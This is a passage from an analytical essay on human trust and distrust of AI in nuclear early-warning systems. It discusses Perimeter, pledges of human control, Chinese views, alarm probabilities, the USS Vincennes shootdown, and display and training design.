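Their example is Perimeter, the retaliation system that the Soviet Union reportedly deployed in 1985 and that Western writers often call Dead Hand. Accounts of how it worked conflict. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the system would give launch authority to the officers on duty in a deep bunker if someone had switched it on, a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil, and the link to the General Staff was dead. Borrie uses the name Dead Hand only for this arrangement and treats Perimeter as a separate system of rockets that would broadcast the launch order. Horowitz notes that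 specialists also disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed Perimeter.

In both SIPRI accounts, Perimeter checked for signs of a nuclear explosion before giving people in the bunker authority to launch, and they kept the final decision. A false satellite alarm like Petrov's would not have been enough to give them that authority. According to Borrie, the Soviet Union apparently thought the system would make a hasty launch less likely, because leaders could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation was assured. If so, automating retaliation may have reduced the pressure to believe an early warning. The risk was that a few officers would have the power to launch. Perimeter therefore supports the prediction that insecure states automate more, but it does not show that they trust warnings more.

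The American case also fits the prediction. The United States had rockets that could broadcast launch orders, but it never built them into a system like Dead Hand because it feared an accident. Still, two countries are a small sample, and Horowitz also suggests that autocratic leaders may prefer risky automation because they distrust their own soldiers. The Soviet Union was both insecure and autocratic, so its choice cannot show which motive mattered more.

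In a 2026 article, Horowitz keeps the second-strike prediction but calls it an empirical question. His main recent example is Russian interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons such as Poseidon, an underwater drone. But these weapons are for delivering a strike, so they reveal little about how Russian officers would treat a warning. He also thinks North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, may find automation more tempting than states with secure arsenals do.

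### How far military caution goes

Horowitz expects military caution to prevent the most reckless uses of AI, because armed forces want their systems to work, test them strictly and dislike giving up control of their most destructive weapons. He writes that in the United States, the difficulty of validating AI is a key obstacle to using it in critical systems. He therefore doubts that a military would fully automate early warning, though one that feared losing its leaders in a first strike might be more tempted to.

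This argument is stronger for launch decisions than for warning aids. Caution may keep a system out of service for years, but once it passes its tests, officers have an official reason to trust it. The West Point cadets responded to assurances of this kind. Competition could also weaken caution. Boulanin and colleagues warn that a state afraid of falling behind might lower its safety standards to field AI sooner.

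Horowitz has also changed his account of when over-trust is most likely. In his earlier version, it followed years of success. In the 2026 article, it comes first, when enthusiasm for a system exceeds what the system can do. A trust gap follows, and then users learn how much to trust the system as they gain knowledge and experience. On this view, users are more likely to over-trust a new warning system than one that has worked for twenty years.

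Both versions are theories, and Horowitz says there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about AI and nuclear stability. The more hopeful version seems doubtful for early warning, because officers never see how the system performs in a real attack. Horowitz suggests that slightly too much doubt about a good missile-detection algorithm could be a useful hedge.

### What governments have adopted and promised

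Nuclear forces have been slow to adopt newer computing. The US military reportedly replaced the floppy disks in one nuclear command system only in 2019. But Borrie wrote that year that it would be surprising if nobody was yet applying machine learning to early warning. In spring 2026, Horowitz found only "nascent evidence, at best" of how militaries would bring recent AI into their nuclear systems. Because militaries keep these systems secret, outsiders cannot tell how many warning officers already use AI.

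Governments have been more open about their promises. The United States pledged in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions ..." on nuclear use. Britain, France and the United States set out shared principles that year in a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons.

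According to Horowitz, these four states have said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. He does not list Russia, although Boulanin and colleagues cite Russian statements in favor of human control. In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues found no formal agreement preventing any nuclear-armed state from fully automating its command and control. A global commission on military AI called for legally binding limits in 2025, but in 2026 Horowitz still treated an agreement on human control of launch decisions as a proposal.

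A promise of human control does not prevent automation bias, because it covers who makes the decision but not why that person believes an attack is coming. A president could order retaliation because an AI system reported missiles and nobody questioned the report, and the promise would still be kept. Horowitz's proposed agreement would allow AI in early warning as long as a person decided whether to launch. The American pledge also covers the actions that inform the president, but an officer who approved every alarm would still count as a human in the loop.

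A rule that requires a particular check would do more to reduce over-trust. Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had to alert the bomber crews at any indication of a missile attack. After the false alarms, SAC required the duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's report with the data coming directly from the sensors.

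## When is distrust of a warning system the greater danger?

Strategic Air Command's new rule required its duty officer to check a report from NORAD against the sensors, which could work only if the officer trusted the sensors. In 1979 and 1980, officers dismissed false warnings of attack within minutes because satellites and radars showed no missiles, and they could not have done so if they had doubted every machine.

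Habitual skepticism means discounting a system's reports whatever its record. If officers treat every alarm as a glitch, even a hundredfold cut in false alarms brings no benefit. Habitual skepticism can also delay a true warning, and even a government that would never launch on warning needs that time to get bombers off the ground and move its leaders to safety. An officer who disregards the system must also rely on something else, which may be worse. In the algorithm-aversion experiments, many people chose a human forecaster over a better statistical model.

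Hersman, Younis and colleagues describe the traditional view that better warning makes a crisis safer by giving leaders more time and reducing the pressure to use weapons before losing them. But leaders get these benefits only if they believe the system, including when it reports no attack. A leader who expects a surprise attack and distrusts that report has a reason to strike first.

### China and the fear of a missed attack

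In 2018, SIPRI researcher Lora Saalman reviewed 904 Chinese technical texts on AI. The Chinese writers worried mainly about false negatives, unlike American military analysts, according to *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026).

The difference makes sense for a country that long kept a small nuclear force. Missing a warning would be a disaster for any state, but a state can still retaliate if enough of its weapons survive the attack. If few would survive, it could lose its whole deterrent. Boulanin and colleagues report that one expert at a SIPRI workshop on East Asia feared that better American forces could delay another state's second strike until it became a "third strike", too late to matter.

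By this reasoning, China's fear of missing an attack should fade as its forces become harder to destroy. RAND, an American research organization, judges that China already has a secure second-strike capability. Yet the Pentagon assessed in December 2025 that China was using radars and infrared satellites so that it could strike back before the first warheads detonate. Chinese planners may be less sure of their forces than RAND is, or they may want a fast response for other reasons.

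The 904 texts are also limited evidence, because engineers write about problems they hope to solve, and commanders may have different priorities. Chinese researchers have since published several studies on suppressing false alarms, and in 2021 a writer in the armed forces' newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as arguments against automated retaliation. Still, Richter and Tom found that most Chinese proposals were technical fixes rather than procedures that might slow a response. They think China probably does not require two independent kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, but concede that outsiders cannot know this with high confidence.

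Some Chinese experts hope AI will reduce misjudgment. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, cites a 2018 Tsinghua University report that argued better reconnaissance gives leaders more credible information when nuclear-armed states distrust one another and cannot guess each other's intentions. Other Chinese experts are more wary. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, describes a continuing debate about the vulnerabilities of using AI to process warning data.

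### How likely is it that an alarm is real?

The right amount of doubt depends on how often the system errs and how likely an attack was before the warning. The following numbers are hypothetical.

Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000, and the chance of an attack on any night is one in 100,000. Over 100 million nights, there would be 1,000 attacks. The detector would catch 990 of them and give about 100,000 false alarms, so an alarm would mean about a 1 percent chance of attack.

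The same result follows from a general rule. The odds of an attack after an alarm equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the detection rate and divided by the false-alarm rate. Here an alarm multiplies the odds by 990, raising them from about one to 100,000 to about one to 100.

| Situation | Chance of attack that night | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector, calm period | 1 in 100,000 | 1 night in 1,000 | About 1% |
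| Better detector, calm period | 1 in 100,000 | 1 night in 100,000 | About 50% |
| First detector, crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 night in 1,000 | About 50% |
| Better detector, crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 night in 100,000 | About 99% |

An officer who dismissed every alarm would be right 99 times in 100 with the first detector in a calm period, but wrong 99 times in 100 with the better detector in a crisis.

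The crisis figures are uncertain because they depend on the chance of attack, which is a political judgment that no sensor can measure. Soviet leaders in 1983 might have put that chance at one in 1,000 or higher. If it was still one in 100,000, their fear would have made them more inclined to believe an alarm without making the alarm more likely to be real. A crisis can also raise the false-alarm rate.

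If an independent radar detects 90 percent of attacks once the warheads have risen above its horizon, and almost never gives a false alarm, its silence after that point is about ten times as likely without an attack as with one. If an alarm has left the chance of attack at 50 percent, that silence lowers it to about 9 percent. But before the warheads could have risen into view, the radar would show nothing in either case, so the chance would stay at 50 percent. In 1983 this blind period would have lasted about 15 minutes. A skeptical officer could easily mistake this early silence for evidence that the alarm was false.

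Even an informative silence from the warning system may not settle whether there is an attack. If the chance of attack starts at 99 percent, as in the table's last row, the silence would lower it only to about 91 percent.

An alarm that is probably false can still justify a precaution. If the chance of a real attack is 1 percent, a precaution is worth taking when omitting it in a real attack would be more than about 100 times as bad as taking it needlessly. Waking a commander easily passes this test. Starting bomber engines may pass it too, although the other side could notice and become alarmed. Launching missiles is very different, because a mistaken launch would start the war that the warning system is meant to help prevent, and a state with a secure second strike loses much less by waiting. Distrust therefore does most harm when it stops officers from taking reversible steps that do little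 harm if the alarm is false. An article in War on the Rocks, a national-security website, raises the possibility of a delayed launch order, which might let a president respond to a warning without acting on it immediately.

### Did the crew of the USS Vincennes distrust their machine?

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Boulanin and colleagues call the incident a famous example of lack of trust, in which operators ignore relevant information or override a system because of incorrect assumptions. They cite a case study from a university naval course, not the official inquiry.

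Rear Admiral William Fogarty led that inquiry, which appears in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). In an endorsement reviewing it, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis, the ship's combat system, had performed as designed and collected accurate sensor data.

The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that also served military aircraft. It flew toward the ship and did not answer radio challenges. Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire after he learned of the aircraft.

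Aegis detected the airliner's civilian identification signal. But an operator also received a type of military signal that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced that the aircraft was an F-14. He had pointed his identification equipment at the airfield, and it did not automatically follow the airliner. The signal most likely came from an F-14 on the ground, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but no one else in the control room questioned the identification.

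The crew's other major error concerned altitude. Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. A crew member then reported that it was descending, as an attacker might, when it was climbing through 13,000 feet. Three others also believed it was descending, though perhaps not independently. About 20 to 30 seconds after the first such report, Rogers decided to fire.

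Investigators could not satisfactorily explain the altitude error. A less authoritative account, Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, attributes it to the ship's computer, which had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a US Navy jet. By this account, when someone asked about the old number, the answer "descending" correctly described the jet, not the airliner.

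The case partly fits the SIPRI description, because the crew failed to use accurate data and acted on incorrect assumptions. But Crowe's review contains no sign that they thought Aegis unreliable. The system had not identified the aircraft as an airliner, so the crew had no such identification to override, and Crowe noted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. The crew first believed the aircraft was an F-14 because they accepted a signal on a machine and attributed it to the wrong aircraft. Expectation, confusing displays and too little time explain the accident better than distrust does.

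Crowe doubted that either error was decisive, because even without them Rogers would have had to treat the aircraft as possibly hostile. But Crowe was defending a commander from his own service, and had at first told the public that the airliner was diving and outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing and inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

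Whatever the cause, the crew's failure to use accurate data contributed to a false positive. People who disregard a machine may see an attack that isn't there, as well as miss a real one, which is the error researchers often associate with distrust of warning systems.

### What AI could improve

The simplest argument for AI in early warning is that it could turn the first detector in the example into the better one. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) says an AI model can recognize patterns faster and analyze data more comprehensively than a person, which could give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Depp and Scharre (2024) also expect better detection to strengthen deterrence by reducing the risk of a surprise attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) suggests using AI to combine data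 from many sensors and resolve conflicting signals more quickly.

Combining sensors can reduce the effect of an error in any one of them and keep the system working if one fails. But Richter and Tom warn that a single combined verdict can hide which sensors support it. Suppose the radar detects nothing, and software takes this into account when it reports a 50 percent chance of attack. An officer who then lowers the estimate to 9 percent because the radar detected nothing has counted the same evidence twice. To avoid this, the display must show what each sensor contributed.

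A faster warning gives leaders more time to think only if they do not use it to launch sooner. Boulanin and colleagues point out that AI can also speed up warfare and so shorten the time commanders have to decide.

Lin also argues that an AI combining all early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the simulated attack of November 1979 for a real one, because a realistic training tape contains all the signs of a real attack. His argument holds for an AI that receives only the contaminated data. In 1979 the satellites and radars showed no missiles, so an AI with direct access to them might have detected the discrepancy, as the officers did. The risk therefore depends on the AI's data sources as well as its reasoning.

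Lin lists conditions that make AI less risky in nuclear forces, including time for people to review its output, clear facts to judge it against, and a way to keep working without it. Early warning meets these conditions poorly. Officers have only minutes for review and no real attack to judge the system against. The better detector would give a false alarm about once in 270 years, so peacetime service alone could not confirm even its lower false-alarm rate. Engineers would have to infer that rate from simulations and from smaller, more frequent errors, so some skepticism about it is reasonable.

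### Which technical assumptions have dated?

In 2019, Boulanin described machine learning as brittle, opaque, easy to deceive and liable to fail when a task differed even slightly from its training. Brittleness is now dated as a general description of AI, because general-purpose models handle many tasks they weren't specifically trained for. The 2020 SIPRI report also predicted that recent advances would take many years, if not decades, to become military capabilities. By early 2024, the US military was already using AI to process satellite images and drone video, according to Depp and Scharre.

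Depp and Scharre's view that AI often lacks the contextual understanding Petrov used is less convincing now. Given the briefings Petrov received on American war plans, a current model could also conclude that five missiles made no sense as a first strike. If those briefings were wrong, they would mislead the model just as they would have misled Petrov.

Lin notes that people generally cannot turn the numbers inside an advanced AI model into rules they understand, so an officer may not be able to find out why it raised an alarm. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* accepts that AI has become much more capable, but notes that it has historically been hard to make AI resist deliberate deception and that training data on nuclear war is still lacking.

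### Designing for calibrated trust

A system's wording may affect how readily officers believe its reports. Petrov's screen showed "launch", a conclusion drawn only from infrared light that his satellite had detected. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a system could report the measurement, "flash", and leave the officer to decide what caused it. Depp and Scharre similarly think that reporting "fueling" rather than "preparing to launch" might lead an analyst to seek more information.

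The narrower wording adds a step for the officer when there may be only minutes to spare. After enough drills, officers might also read "flash" as "launch" automatically. Narrowing the wording is a plausible idea, but neither paper reports an experiment on it.

Raw measurements can be hard to use under pressure. The Vincennes crew had correct altitude data but misjudged whether the aircraft was climbing. Crowe therefore recommended that the Navy consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the ship's large display, which would be calculated from the measurements without judging the pilot's intentions. A missile-warning display could likewise calculate a track's speed and direction without calling it an attack.

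A display could also show the system's uncertainty, but a single probability of attack would combine the sensor evidence with someone's political judgment. It would be clearer to show how many times more likely the signal is in an attack than on an ordinary night, which would be 990 for the first detector, and let commanders judge the danger separately. That number would still depend on simulated attacks and could look more exact than it is. A display of uncertainty could also change what officers believe without making them more accurate, like the testing labels shown to the West Point cadets.

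The evidence for training is stronger. It made people in the flight-simulator experiments less likely to follow wrong instructions, and occasional failures seem to keep users alert. Exercises with false alarms could therefore help, though nobody has shown that the effect would last through years of quiet duty. These exercises also need to be strictly separate from live systems, because the alarm of November 1979 began with simulated data.

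Officers who practiced only on false alarms would learn to reject every alarm. Exercises should therefore also include attacks that the system detects and attacks that it misses, and instructors should count how often officers trust the system when it is wrong and how often they distrust it when it is right. If instructors counted only rejected false alarms, an officer who rejected every alarm would get a perfect score.
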